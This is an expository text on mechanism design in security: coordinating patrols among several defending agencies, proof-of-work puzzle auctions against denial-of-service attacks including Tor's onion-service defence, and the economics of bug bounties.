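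1. Start with any truthful coordinator that honours the weak guarantee, and give two of the defenders one boat each. Each defender ranks the sites by where it would prefer the attack. If *j* sites rank below a given site, an attack there is worth *j* to the defender if the site is unguarded and *j* + ½ if it is guarded. The coordinator receives these payoffs, and the site where its plan draws the attack wins the election.
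2. This voting rule is truthful because the coordinator is.
3. Every site can win. Suppose that all the defenders rank the same site first but that, without coordination, the attack would fall elsewhere. In equilibrium the sites are equally attractive and all have some protection, so a defender guarding the favourite site could leave it and draw the attack there. That defender would gain, so this wasn't an equilibrium after all. Without coordination, the attack must therefore fall on the shared favourite, and the weak guarantee forces the coordinator to choose it too.
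4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one defender is a dictator. Now suppose that another defender with a boat fears an attack on the dictator's favourite site most. The coordinator draws the attack there anyway, which is worth at most ½ to this defender. By leaving its boat at that site, the defender could have secured at least 1 on its own, so the coordinator has broken the weak guarantee.

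A dictatorship, in which one agency (such as the one with the most boats) decides for everyone, is truthful, and it is also efficient if the coordinator breaks ties sensibly. But the other agencies might do worse than they would alone, and then they would have no reason to lend their boats.

### Orders that a defender would rather ignore

Even a coordinator that knows every agency's values may be unable to control the agencies' boats. An agency ordered to guard a site that it would like to see attacked has a reason to stay away. If the coast guard in the table were ordered to guard the marina, it could leave its post, wait for the attacker to notice, and raise its payoff from 2.67 to at least 4.

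Gan and colleagues prove that efficiency, the weak guarantee and obedience can't always hold together. Their example has five sites and three defenders, each with one boat, and the defenders' payoffs are non-overlapping.

| Defender | Sites, from the most feared attack to the least feared |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | c, b, a, d, e |
| 3 | e, d, c, b, a |

The attacker gains 1 from an unguarded a, b or c, 0.7 from an unguarded d or e, and nothing from a guarded site. Without coordination, each defender can keep him away from the site it fears most, which rules out a, c and e. Defender 3 can also keep him away from d by splitting its time equally between d and e, because the other two boats, moving independently, can't protect a, b and c well enough to make d the best target. That leaves only b, and the weak guarantee requires the coordinator to keep the attack there.

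An efficient plan makes all five sites equally attractive. If one site were less attractive than the others, the coordinator could move some of its protection to the site under attack. With three boats, this means a coverage of 27/41 (66%) at a, b and c, and 21/41 (51%) at d and e. (The paper prints 24/31 and 21/31, which would take 3.7 boats, but its argument also works with the corrected figures.)

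Defenders 1 and 2 would rather see an attack on d or e than on b, so neither will guard d or e. Defender 3 would have to guard both with its one boat, but their coverage adds up to 42/41, more than one boat can provide. The theorem doesn't show how much efficiency the defenders would have to give up to make the orders self-enforcing. Gan and his co-authors leave open how to compute the best obedient plan, since the usual methods for finding such equilibria don't work here.

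### The constrained welfare mechanism

If the defenders report honestly and follow orders, the coordinator can combine efficiency with the weak guarantee. Gan and his co-authors' mechanism, which they call CSW-Max, has three steps:

1. Work out an uncoordinated equilibrium, in which the defenders use patrols *X* and the attack falls on site *τ*.
2. For each site *t* in turn, look for the best joint coverage *c* that draws the attack to *t*, by solving a linear program (a maximisation problem in which every formula is linear).
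3. Choose the plan with the highest total payoff to the defenders.

The linear program for site *t* is

*maximise Σ_i U_i(c, t)*

*subject to U_i(c, t) ≥ U_i(X, τ) for every defender i*

*A(c, j) ≤ A(c, t) for every site j*

*Σ_j c_j ≤ K and 0 ≤ c_j ≤ 1*

Here *U_i* is defender *i*'s expected payoff, *A* is the attacker's, and *K* is the number of boats. The first constraint is the guarantee, the second ensures that the attacker prefers *t*, and the last line limits the plan to the boats available.

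In the table with the oil dock, ferry terminal and marina, the program for the dock has no solution because the coast guard would get at most 1, less than its guaranteed 2.62. The program for the marina has no solution either, because the police would get less than their guaranteed payoff. For the terminal, the best coverage is two-thirds, since any more would leave another site with less coverage and divert the attacker there. The coordinator therefore chooses this plan, which raises the total payoff from 5.24 to 5.33.

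At least one of the programs always has a solution, because the uncoordinated patrols satisfy every constraint when *t* is *τ*. The chosen plan is also efficient. A plan that helped one defender without hurting another would meet the same constraints and have a higher total, so the coordinator would have chosen it. The procedure runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the number of sites and defenders.

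If there are several uncoordinated equilibria, the mechanism guarantees each defender only the payoff it would get in the one the mechanism computes, so an agency that currently does better in a different equilibrium could lose by joining. The mechanism also adds up payoffs that have no common unit. If the police multiplied all their figures by ten, their preferences would not change, but the coordinator would give them more weight whenever it had a choice between plans.

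### Starting from patrols that everyone can see

A coordinator that can observe the current patrols needs less information from the defenders. Suppose the defenders are already in an uncoordinated equilibrium, every site is partially protected, and payoffs are non-overlapping. The coordinator can then keep the attack at the same site and use the pooled boats to cover that site as much as possible. In the example, this raises the terminal's coverage from 61.8% to 66.7%.

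Gan and colleagues prove that this variant is efficient and truthful and satisfies the weak guarantee. It is truthful because the plan doesn't depend on the defenders' reports. The coordinator doesn't need them, since every defender wants the attacked site to have more coverage. It is efficient because moving the attack to another site that a defender already guards would hurt at least that defender. That defender must prefer the attack to stay where it is, because otherwise it would withdraw its patrol and draw the attacker there.

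The defenders could still misrepresent their preferences through their patrols if they knew that a coordinator was coming. If both agencies fear an attack on the dock most and the attacker currently targets the terminal, the coast guard could start guarding the terminal heavily. If the attacker then moved to the marina, the coordinator might treat an attack there as the status quo and preserve it. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the starting equilibrium reflects the defenders' true preferences.

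The 2022 journal version, *Defense coordination in security games*, by Gan, Elkind and colleagues, adds impossibility results and gives a mechanism for every combination of the four properties that those results do not rule out. The main conclusion is still that no mechanism can have all four.

When patrols must cover several sites at once, there may be no uncoordinated equilibrium to use as a baseline. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, give an example in which four sites form a square. One agency patrols mainly along the rows and the other along the columns, and they disagree about which diagonal they would rather see attacked. Wherever the attack falls, one agency can divert it by shifting its patrols, so no equilibrium exists. A guarantee that no agency will be worse off than in an uncoordinated equilibrium then has no meaning. With two defenders,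 an equilibrium always exists if patrols may skip sites on their route, but this result relies on a simpler model in which coverage affects where the attack falls but not how much damage it does.

### Coalitions that nobody wants to leave

The agencies could also negotiate a joint plan without asking a coordinator to satisfy all four properties. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games* (2021), look for plans in the *core*. A plan is in the core if no group of defenders can leave and be sure of making all its members better off, whatever the remaining defenders do.

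They prove that the core always contains a plan uniting all the defenders and that a fast algorithm can find one. The algorithm first calculates the coverage each site would have if all the boats together made the sites equally attractive. The defenders then contribute their boats' time one after another. Each starts with the site where it most fears an attack, fills it to the required level and moves on to the next. The attacker strikes the last site to reach its required level.

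For the payoffs in the table, the coast guard fills the dock and gives its remaining time to the terminal. The police fill the marina and then finish the terminal, so the result is the same as under CSW-Max. But if both agencies fear an attack on the dock most, the order matters:

| Who contributes first | First agency's contribution | Second agency's contribution | Attacked site |
|---|---|---|---|
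| Coast guard | Dock 2/3, terminal 1/3 | Marina 2/3, terminal 1/3 | Terminal, the police's favourite |
| Police | Dock 2/3, marina 1/3 | Terminal 2/3, marina 1/3 | Marina, the coast guard's favourite |

Both plans are in the core, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Other kinds of arrangement are harder to find. Even with two defenders, it is NP-hard to decide whether the core contains any plan in which they stay separate. A stricter version of the core, which also rules out departures that help some members and harm none, can be empty.

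Mutzari and colleagues point out that their approach, unlike a coordination mechanism, doesn't need a trusted third party or honest reports. However, the algorithm uses every defender's payoffs, so someone has to know them. If the coast guard contributes first and falsely claims that it most fears an attack on the terminal, it fills the terminal and gives the rest of its time to the dock. The police then finish the dock and fill the marina, which is where the coast guard wanted the attack.

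The definition of the core also lets the remaining defenders retaliate against those who leave. Mutzari and his co-authors acknowledge that this may not be a credible threat. But the plan their algorithm produces doesn't depend on retaliation, because the proof only requires the remaining defenders to keep patrolling their own shares. If the police leave to patrol on their own, for example, they won't gain as long as the coast guard carries on as before.

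Stability is harder to achieve if the remaining defenders split up and pursue their own interests. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) gives an example with four defenders in two pairs. An attack on any site gives each member of one pair at most 1 and each member of the other at most 6, so no plan can guarantee all four more than an average of 3.5. But the members of either pair could get at least 4 each by leaving, so no plan is stable.

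The 2022 paper mainly addresses a weakness in earlier solutions, which depend on knowing the attacker's preferences exactly. In the pooled plan for the dock, terminal and marina, all three sites have the same coverage. If the attacker values the dock just 1% more than the planners think, he attacks the dock instead of the terminal, and the coast guard's payoff falls from 2.67 to 0.67. The researchers therefore model an attacker who usually, but not always, chooses one of the best targets, so that his behaviour changes smoothly as coverage changes. They prove that approximately stable plans still exist and remain approximately stable when the estimates are slightly wrong.

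An imprecise attacker also makes compromise easier, because the defenders can use small differences in coverage to influence how likely he is to attack each site. When both agencies fear an attack on the dock most, they could make the terminal and the marina equally likely targets. Each agency would then expect about 3.67, instead of one getting 4.67 and the other 2.67.

### Would side payments help?

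The Gibbard–Satterthwaite argument no longer applies when payments are allowed, because defenders can then express how strongly they prefer one site to another. Suppose the police would pay up to $3,000 to have the attack fall on the terminal rather than the marina, and the coast guard would pay up to $2,000 for the reverse. Under the VCG mechanism, the coordinator chooses the terminal and charges the police $2,000. Neither agency can gain by misreporting these amounts.

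But the money can't simply go to the coast guard, which could then claim that the marina was worth $2,900 to it and collect that amount. And if the attack would have hit the marina without coordination, the coast guard loses about $2,000 by joining. Somebody has to compensate it, just as somebody had to subsidise firms to join the security tax schemes.

The same conflict arises in trade between a buyer and a seller. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) credits Myerson and Satterthwaite with the result that efficiency can fail when private information, voluntary participation and budget balance are combined. The VCG mechanism gives up budget balance, and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme gives up voluntary participation. Side payments would therefore replace one set of conflicts with another. An outside sponsor, such as a national government overseeing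 both agencies, could cover a deficit, but two navies are unlikely to have such a sponsor.

### Would repeated dealings help?

Agencies that work together for years can reward honesty with future favours instead of money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows how to do this when the same kind of decision arises many times. Each participant gets a budget of reports, so it can claim each preference only as often as it is expected to have it.

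For example, suppose the two agencies have to choose between the terminal and the marina every month, and each has a strong preference in about half of the months. Each may claim a strong preference six times a year. If only one agency makes a claim in a given month, it gets its choice, and otherwise they toss a coin. An agency that makes a claim in a month when it hardly cares has one fewer left for the months when it has a strong preference.

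The budget won't fit perfectly, because an agency may have strong preferences in eight months of a particular year. The typical mismatch is about 1.7 months out of 12, or 14%. Over 1,200 decisions it would be about 17, or 1.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss from private information becomes negligible as the number of independent decisions grows. Their method requires no payments and withstands manipulation by groups. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds, and the share of false reports still shrinks towards zero.

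*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) notes that a promise of future service can encourage honesty much as money does, though some designs require an authority that can commit to keeping the promise. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) finds that results can approach the ideal exponentially fast if the arrangement continues indefinitely, but not if it has a fixed end. A joint patrol agreement that expires after two years might therefore work less well than an open-ended one.

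Repetition helps most when the agencies' priorities change from month to month. This may be true of fishing patrols that follow the season's catch. It is less likely at a port, where an attack on the oil dock may be the coast guard's main worry every month. Its preferences in different months are then not independent, and a budget that made it name each site equally often would force it to lie. The coordinator could set the budget to match the coast guard's permanent priorities, but it would first have to learn them, and the coast guard could lie about those too.

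## Auctions paid in computation against denial-of-service attacks

The coordinator of a joint patrol knows which agencies are taking part, but a server on the internet often can't tell who is sending it requests. In a *denial-of-service attack*, someone floods a server with so many requests that it has no time or memory left for its real users. The attacker in the patrol models only watches the allocation and responds to it, whereas this one competes for the resource directly, with requests that look like everyone else's. The server can't bill strangers, and asking them how badly they need the service is pointless, but it can require their computers to spend time on computation in return for service.

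In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed payments in computation to deter junk email, and in 1999 other researchers applied them to denial-of-service attacks. The defender had to set a price without knowing how much computing power the attacker had. If the price is too low, the attacker pays it and continues, and if it is too high, honest users suffer. Wang and Reiter (2003), in *Defending against denial-of-service attacks with puzzle auctions*, let the bidders determine the price.

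### The puzzle auction

The payment is the answer to a puzzle based on a *hash function*, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. The server issues a number *N_s*, which it changes from time to time, and the client adds a number *N_c* of its own. The client then looks for a value *X* such that

*h(N_s, N_c, X)*

begins with *m* zeros. The only practical method is to keep trying. Each extra zero halves the chance that a given *X* will work, so the client expects to try 2^*m* values, but the server can check the answer with a single hash. The client chooses the difficulty, *m*, and this is its bid.

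The server has a queue with a limited number of places. Wang and Reiter (2007), in *A multi-layer framework for puzzle-based denial-of-service defense*, set out the procedure in full:

1. The client sends a request without solving a puzzle.
2. If the queue has room, the server accepts the request. If not, the server compares it with the lowest bid in the queue and keeps the higher of the two. The new request loses a tie.
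3. The server notifies the client whose request it has dropped and sends it the current *N_s*.
4. That client solves a harder puzzle and tries again, until it gets served or reaches the most work it is willing to do.

When there is no attack, nobody solves any puzzles. During an attack, an honest client raises its bid only after a refusal, so it stops just above the level the attacker can sustain. Bidding in steps wastes very little work, because a value that failed at difficulty 12 would also fail at 13, and the client can resume its search where it stopped. As long as *N_s* stays the same, reaching difficulty 15 in steps takes the same expected work as starting there.

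### Payment without a report

This is an *all-pay auction*, in which losers also forfeit their bids, because the client does the work before the server decides and the server can't give the time back. Doing the work first also means that nobody has to report anything truthfully. Headquarters could not trust the warehouse manager's claim of $50,000 because he could make it without spending anything. A solved puzzle proves that the client has done the work (or been lucky). The client never reveals what the service is worth to it, and that value only determines when it gives up.

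Bids in an all-pay auction are usually well below the bidders' values. The two managers from the first section each think the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If both must pay their bids, a manager with value *v* bids *v²/20* in equilibrium. A manager with a value of 8 therefore bids 3.2 and wins eight times in ten, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 8 − 3.2 = 3.2, the same as when only the winner paid.

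Headquarters received the managers' money, but nobody receives the computing time, so society loses it. The two managers' bids add up to 3.33 on average, and the winner's value averages 6.67. If they bid wasted work instead of money, half the value of the team would be lost.

In return, the all-pay rule discourages spite. A spiteful substation manager could raise the port's bill for free in the second-price auction, but in the puzzle auction he would have to spend computation on his losing bid. The server therefore doesn't need to identify malicious bidders.

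### What it costs to fill the queue

An honest client needs only one place in the queue, and at difficulty 15 it must compute about 33,000 hashes on average to get it. An attacker has to fill the whole queue, which at the same difficulty requires about 34 million hashes for 1,024 places.

The attacker can divide this work among many machines. Let *L* be the number of places and *Z* the number of attacking machines, each as fast as the client's. By the time they have filled the queue, the client has been able to compute 2^*m* × *L/Z* hashes, and it expects to need 2^*m*. The difficulty cancels out, so the result depends on how many places there are for each attacking machine. For a queue of 1,024 places:

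| Attacking machines | Client's hashes before the queue fills, as a multiple of the expected need | Chance that the client finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

These figures are for a single difficulty level, with both sides starting at the same moment. They also leave out the time the client must then hold its place, which Wang and Reiter's formula includes. In their formula too, more machines help the attacker and a longer queue helps the client.

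Wang and Reiter tested the auction against a common attack on TCP, the protocol that sets up most internet connections. When a client starts to connect, the server reserves some memory and waits for a final reply. The attacker starts thousands of connections and never replies. In the test, the attacker had about ten times the computing power of the honest client, an obsolete 199 MHz machine. Without solving puzzles, it could send 7,000 requests a second, which easily brought down an ordinary server. The puzzle auction kept the server available:

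| Difficulty of the attacker's puzzles | Honest client's average connection time |
|---|---|
| 0 (no puzzles) | 1.3 milliseconds |
| 12 | 58.3 milliseconds |
| 15 | Under 0.5 milliseconds |

Of the difficulty levels tested, 12 was the worst for the client. At 15, the attacker could no longer solve puzzles fast enough to do much harm. These times come from a server that held unfinished connections for about nine seconds. When it held them for three seconds, the worst average time fell to 28.7 milliseconds. With no attack, the auction added 4.6 microseconds to the connection time, raising it from 250.8 to 255.4 microseconds.

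The experiment shows that the auction works in real software and adds very little load to the server. It is weak evidence about large attacks, because the attacker had only ten times the client's computing power, which is small relative to 1,024 places. By the calculation above, the client had about a hundred times as long as it needed. All the machines were also on one campus network, where refusals reach the client almost instantly.

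### A reason to clean hijacked machines

Large attacks usually come from *botnets*, groups of computers that the attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. The owners have little reason to act, because the attack harms others and the software is usually designed not to disturb the owners. Puzzles shift some of the burden to the owners, whose computers have to solve them.

In Wang and Reiter's model, owners of hijacked machines clean them once the puzzles cost at least as much as cleaning would. Suppose cleaning a machine costs its owner $5 in effort. Owners tolerate puzzles that cost them $3 per machine, but remove the attacker's software when the cost reaches $5. The model assumes the worst case, in which each hijacked machine behaves exactly like an honest client, so honest clients face the same $5 cost. The defence therefore works only if the service is worth more than $5 to them.

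Wang and Reiter consider this achievable, and give the example of Microsoft's maintenance service, which is worth more to customers than the trouble of installing patches. This seems less plausible for a visit to an ordinary website. But in practice a hijacked machine might solve puzzles all day while an honest client stopped after one, in which case much easier puzzles would be enough.

The owner of a compromised machine also has to notice the extra processor use. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* argues that people will investigate when their laptop's fan never stops or their phone gets hot. But *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) points out that the attacker's software can run at low priority, so that it yields the processor whenever the owner needs it. Wang and Reiter suggest installing a program that watches for unusual processor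 use, although owners who neglect their security may not install it.

### Tor's version

The largest deployment of the idea is on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. An *onion service* is a website or other service on Tor that also hides its own location. It can't block or limit abusive addresses because it doesn't receive its visitors' addresses. Each request for an introduction also makes the service build a new route through the network, which takes far more work than sending the request.

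Tor introduced its defence in August 2023. In the Tor Project's *Common protocol*, clients "bid" with *effort*, which is roughly the number of attempts they expect to make at a puzzle, so an effort of 200 takes twice as long as one of 100. The client must choose its effort before it starts, because the number is part of the puzzle. Kadianakis, Perry and colleagues (2020), in *A First Take at PoW Over Introduction Circuits*, explain that a client could otherwise claim a very high effort whenever it got lucky. They also chose a puzzle that needs memory and changes its calculations regularly, so that special-purpose chips give little advantage.

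The service handles the request with the highest effort first and breaks ties in favour of the oldest. A request without a puzzle counts as zero effort. If the queue gets too long, the service discards the lower half.

So far this closely resembles the puzzle auction, but Tor's clients have trouble raising their bids after a refusal. The service cannot tell a client that it has dropped the client's request, so the client may wait up to 90 seconds before giving up. The client is then supposed to double its effort, or increase it by half once the effort has reached 1,000, up to a limit of 10,000. The Tor Project's specification describes these retries as the weak link in its current software.

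The service therefore publishes a suggested effort, which starts at zero. Every five minutes, it applies these rules:

- If it has dropped requests above the suggested effort, or a backlog has built up and requests that meet the suggestion are still waiting, it raises the suggestion. The new figure is the total effort of all the requests it accepted into the queue, divided by the number it handled, or the old figure plus one if that is higher.
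- If neither is true and the queue is nearly empty, it cuts the suggestion by a third.
- Otherwise it leaves the suggestion alone.

For example, if the service raises the suggestion after handling 30,000 requests with a total effort of 600,000, the new suggestion is 20. If the attack then stops, the suggestion falls to about 13, then 9, and drops below 1 after 40 minutes.

Clients may bid more or less than the suggestion, but Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) found in *Onions Got Puzzled* that Tor's standard software follows it and that clients' own adjustments have very little effect. In practice, the auction works more like a sale at a posted price.

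Lee and his co-authors also tested the puzzles by flooding their own onion service on the live network for 24 hours, using 30 processor cores. Most honest attempts to connect ran past the 90-second limit without the puzzles, but with them clients waited only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so. This is better evidence than Wang and Reiter's laboratory test, although it still involved a single attacker with modest resources.

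Operators have to turn the defence on. The CIA's onion service uses it, as do some sites that run SecureDrop, a system for whistle-blowers. In June 2024, after weeks of heavy load on the network, gus of the Tor Project urged more operators to turn it on (*Onion Services operators please enable tor PoW defense*, 2024). The defence did not then work with Onionbalance, a tool for spreading one service over several machines.

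### Raising the price for everyone

When a service publishes a suggested effort, an attacker can try to push it beyond what honest clients can manage, instead of outbidding them. Kadianakis and colleagues listed this danger in their original proposal. In 2025, Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this under the existing rules for about $2 an hour. They estimated that raising the suggested effort by flooding the service would cost $479 an hour.

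The attack caused no noticeable congestion, but honest clients still solved the puzzles that the service suggested. Fast computers took over 30 seconds on average to connect, and about one attempt in ten timed out. On slower devices, the average wait exceeded 90 seconds. The posted price let an attacker increase other clients' work with little computation of its own, whereas the all-pay rule had required a lot.

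Lee and his co-authors argue that no update rule can fully solve this. Suppose that an attack lasts for a fraction *α* of the five-minute period. Let *β(α)* be the next suggested effort divided by the effort the attacker put into each request, and let *γ* be the highest value that the rule allows. They measure resistance to real congestion by how strongly the rule reacts, averaged over attacks of every length, and resistance to inflated prices by how far it holds back:

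*∫₀¹ β(α) dα + ∫₀¹ (γ − β(α)) dα = γ*

The two have a fixed sum, so increasing one reduces the other. A service that reacts fully to a ten-second burst is ready if the flood continues, but it also lets an attacker cause five minutes of high prices with ten seconds of work. A service that reacts only to a flood lasting the whole period avoids this but is vulnerable to shorter floods.

The equation follows from the researchers' definitions of the two kinds of resistance. The practical constraint behind it is that Tor can announce only one effort to everybody, and only every few minutes. Wang and Reiter's server avoids this choice because it immediately notifies each client whether its bid was high enough.

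A rule can still strike a better balance than Tor's did. Lee and colleagues proposed raising the suggested effort in proportion to the load over the whole period. They estimated that an attacker would then have to spend $383 an hour to inflate the suggested effort, or 80% of the cost of flooding the service.

Tor's developers acknowledged the problem. In April 2025, *Updating the Proof-of-Work Control Loop* (Aptekar-Cassels, 2025) proposed a different rule. The new rule would compare the number of requests that meet the suggested effort with the number the service could have handled if it had been busy throughout, counting each request equally whenever it arrives. The service would also cap every bid at 10,000, the limit for ordinary clients, so that an attacker with modified software could no longer outbid them all. The proposal doesn't cover one weakness that is in Tor's software rather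 than in the published rules, and Tor still listed that weakness as open in December 2025.

### The argument over email

Attackers with hijacked machines may be able to supply the required computation more easily than honest users. Laurie and Clayton made this argument against the original proposal, in which every email would carry a solved puzzle. They reached two answers for how hard the puzzle would have to be.

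The first assumes that spammers buy their own computers. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as they once had, a spammer could cover his costs and make a reasonable living by sending 2,000 messages a day from each machine. To stop him, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds. An honest user's machine sent about 60 messages a day on average, excluding mailing lists, so the limit would be 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then known ran four times faster on some computers than on others. This reduced the limit for honest users with slow machines to about 8 times normal use.

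The second answer assumes that spammers control a million hijacked machines. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day (one every 346 seconds), which is only about four times normal use.

Laurie and Clayton then looked at one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limits would have stopped 0.6% or 1.6% of them from sending all their messages. Because many people switch on their computers only to send email, they also applied the limits by the hour, which would have affected 5% or 13% of customers. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was unworkable, and warned that other uses of proof of work needed the same kind of analysis.

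Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted these figures but proposed basing the puzzle's difficulty on the sender's reputation. New senders would face a puzzle taking about 350 seconds, falling to 10 seconds after a run of good behaviour. If a filter flagged a message as spam, the sender's next 14 messages would require long puzzles again. In a simulation with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

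The filter accounts for most of the reduction in spam. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user received about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. A filter that caught 99% of the spam would let through less than one spam message a day, or about 2% of the legitimate volume, without anyone solving a puzzle. John Levine, responding to Liu and Camp on CircleID, reported that Dwork had agreed that hijacked machines made her idea unusable for email.

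### Why a queue is easier to defend than an inbox

The case for Tor's puzzles is stronger, because honest and hostile use differ far more. Laurie and Clayton had to allow 60 messages a day while stopping 250. A visitor to an onion service needs one connection, but an attacker must use up the service's whole capacity, which averages 250 requests a second. In addition, visitors solve puzzles only when the service is overloaded.

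Suppose the attacker has *Z* machines, each as fast as the visitor's. At 250 requests a second, they can spend *Z*/250 seconds of computing on each request, so the visitor has to spend slightly longer to outbid them. The Tor Project's *Motivation* describes a small botnet of 500 computers, costing about $400, and a large one of 100,000, costing about $36,000. A visitor could outbid the first in about two seconds but would need nearly seven minutes to outbid the second. The Tor Project hopes to stop single attackers and small botnets, and says that large ones require other defences.

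Even a small botnet could shut out some visitors. Tor's puzzle runs 10 to 40 times more slowly on devices that can't use the fast version of its code, so a puzzle that normally takes two seconds would take them 20 to 80. The Tor Project accepts that people using these devices may be unable to connect during an attack. It hopes that attacks will become rare because they are no longer worthwhile, but admits that it is very hard to measure attacks that never happened.

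Since 2025, many websites have used similar puzzles against scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. One popular tool, Anubis, makes the visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before showing the page. The site sets the amount of work instead of holding an auction, so Laurie and Clayton's kind of calculation applies. At the cloud-computing price Lee and colleagues used, just under 10 cents an hour, a scraper could solve a million one-second puzzles for about $27. That cost won't deter a company that wants the pages, but the puzzle does stop simple scrapers that can't run the code.

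### Bidding with bandwidth

Clients could also bid with bandwidth instead of computation. Walfish, Vutukuru and colleagues (2006), in *DDoS Defense by Offense*, proposed that a server under attack should encourage all its clients to send more traffic. They assume that attackers are already using most of their upload capacity, so only honest clients can respond. Suppose 50 attacking machines each send 100 requests a second, the most their connections allow, and 50 honest clients with the same connections each send one. If the honest clients also send 100 a second, their share of the traffic rises from about 1% to half.

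Bidding with bandwidth needs no puzzles, but it favours people with fast connections, and the extra traffic burdens everyone who shares the same lines. It is meant for attacks that exhaust the server's processor or disk. If the attacker can fill the connection to the server, neither bandwidth bids nor puzzle bids will get through.

For that case, Wang and Reiter designed a separate scheme in which the routers that carry the traffic require puzzle solutions. In a simulation with up to 1,000 attacking machines, honest users could hardly reach a website without the scheme. With it, over 85% of their packets arrived when the puzzles were hard enough. The result depends on many network operators cooperating. When 90% of the routers lacked the scheme, though all those near the website used it, only about half of the honest users' packets got through, or just over 70% with an improved version.

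## Paying outsiders to report software flaws

Many software makers offer a *bug bounty*, a standing offer of money to anyone who finds a security flaw and reports it privately to the maker. The maker is buying private information. The finder knows what the flaw is, how serious it is and perhaps what a criminal would pay for it, while the maker knows none of this until the report arrives. The maker also can't inspect the flaw before buying, because once it has seen the flaw, it no longer needs to pay for it.

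For years nobody knew what a software flaw should cost. In 2005 a researcher known as fearwall tried to sell information about a flaw in Microsoft Excel, and told The Register (2005) that public auctions would push companies towards safer software. A Swiss company opened an auction site for unpatched flaws in July 2007. Vaas (2007) reports in *Bug Brokers* that researchers liked the idea of a fair price but complained that they couldn't tell who ran the site. In 2013 Yahoo was paying $12.50 per flaw, according to a press report that Wheeler (2013) cites.

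### A reward that rises until someone claims it

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using the price of a flaw as a measure of security. He defined a product's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for every new flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. It can then say that breaking its product costs at least $20,000. If it can buy a flaw in a competitor's product for $5,000, it can say that the competitor's product is easier to break.

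A fixed offer of $20,000 overpays for any flaw that someone would have found for $500. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Under the rules in Ozment's *Bug Auctions* (2004), the reward rises steadily until someone reports a flaw, then drops back to its minimum. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A trusted third party checks the report, ranks the flaw's severity and pays a fixed fraction of the reward for minor flaws. With a minimum of $100 and a rise of $1 an hour, the reward reaches $436 after two weeks without a report.

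A tester who has found a flaw may wait for a higher reward. Suppose the reward *R* rises by *r* an hour, and the chance that someone else reports the same flaw in the next hour is *λ*. Waiting an hour gains *r* but carries an expected loss of *λR*, so the tester waits while *r > λR* and reports when the reward reaches *r/λ*. If the reward rises by $1 an hour and the chance is 0.5%, the tester reports at $200. If the chance is 0.1%, the tester waits until the reward reaches $1,000. The final reward therefore reflects how many rivals could find the flaw as well as how hard it was to find, which makes it a less exact measure of security than Schechter hoped.

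Ozment recognised this scheme as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the buyer's price climbs until a seller accepts it. Like other auctions in which the winner's own bid sets the price, it isn't truthful. But a second-price auction would have to stay open while rival bids came in, and a tester could sell the flaw to criminals in the meantime. With the rising reward, the tester can accept the current price at any time.

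Ozment also lists ways to cheat. Testers could agree to hold back their reports until the reward is high, though this is harder if nobody knows how many testers there are. An engineer at the company could plant a subtle flaw and share the reward with a friend outside. Ozment suggests sting operations and legal penalties, but doubts that they would remove the risk. The company can also cheat by claiming that it already knew about a flaw, or by having an accomplice report a planted one to reset a high reward. The third party can prevent false claims of prior knowledge, but only concern for its reputation discourages the company from using an accomplice.

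The guarantee may also be expensive. Products often attract a burst of reports just after release, when customers start using them in ways the testers didn't foresee. A company that advertises a $20,000 reward and receives 20 valid reports owes $400,000, and the 20 patches may make its product look less safe than a competitor's untested one.

### Report it or sell it

An unclaimed reward shows only that nobody has found a flaw and preferred the reward to the alternatives. A finder who cares only about money and risk reports a flaw if

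*R + K − L ≥ B − qF*

*R* is the reward, *K* is the value of the finder's improved reputation, and *L* is the expected cost of legal trouble from reporting, which a promise not to sue can reduce. For a sale on the illegal market, *B* is the price, *q* is the chance of getting caught, and *F* is the cost of the punishment.

Suppose the reward is $10,000, the reputation is worth $3,000, the legal risk costs $1,000, a criminal would pay $40,000, and the punishment would cost the finder $100,000. The table shows how the choice changes.

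| Case | Value of reporting | Value of selling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of getting caught | $12,000 | $20,000 | Sell |
| Same, with a reward of $20,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | Report |
| Original reward, 30% chance of getting caught | $12,000 | $10,000 | Report |
| Original reward, 2% chance of getting caught | $12,000 | $38,000 | Sell |

The company needn't match the illegal price, because a seller on the illegal market also risks being caught by the police. But the company can't observe *q*, and a reward that persuades a finder in one country may be far too low in another where the police rarely act. The company will also pay many people who would have reported the flaw anyway. Ozment notes that researchers were already reporting flaws without payment, for the reputation or because they enjoyed the work.

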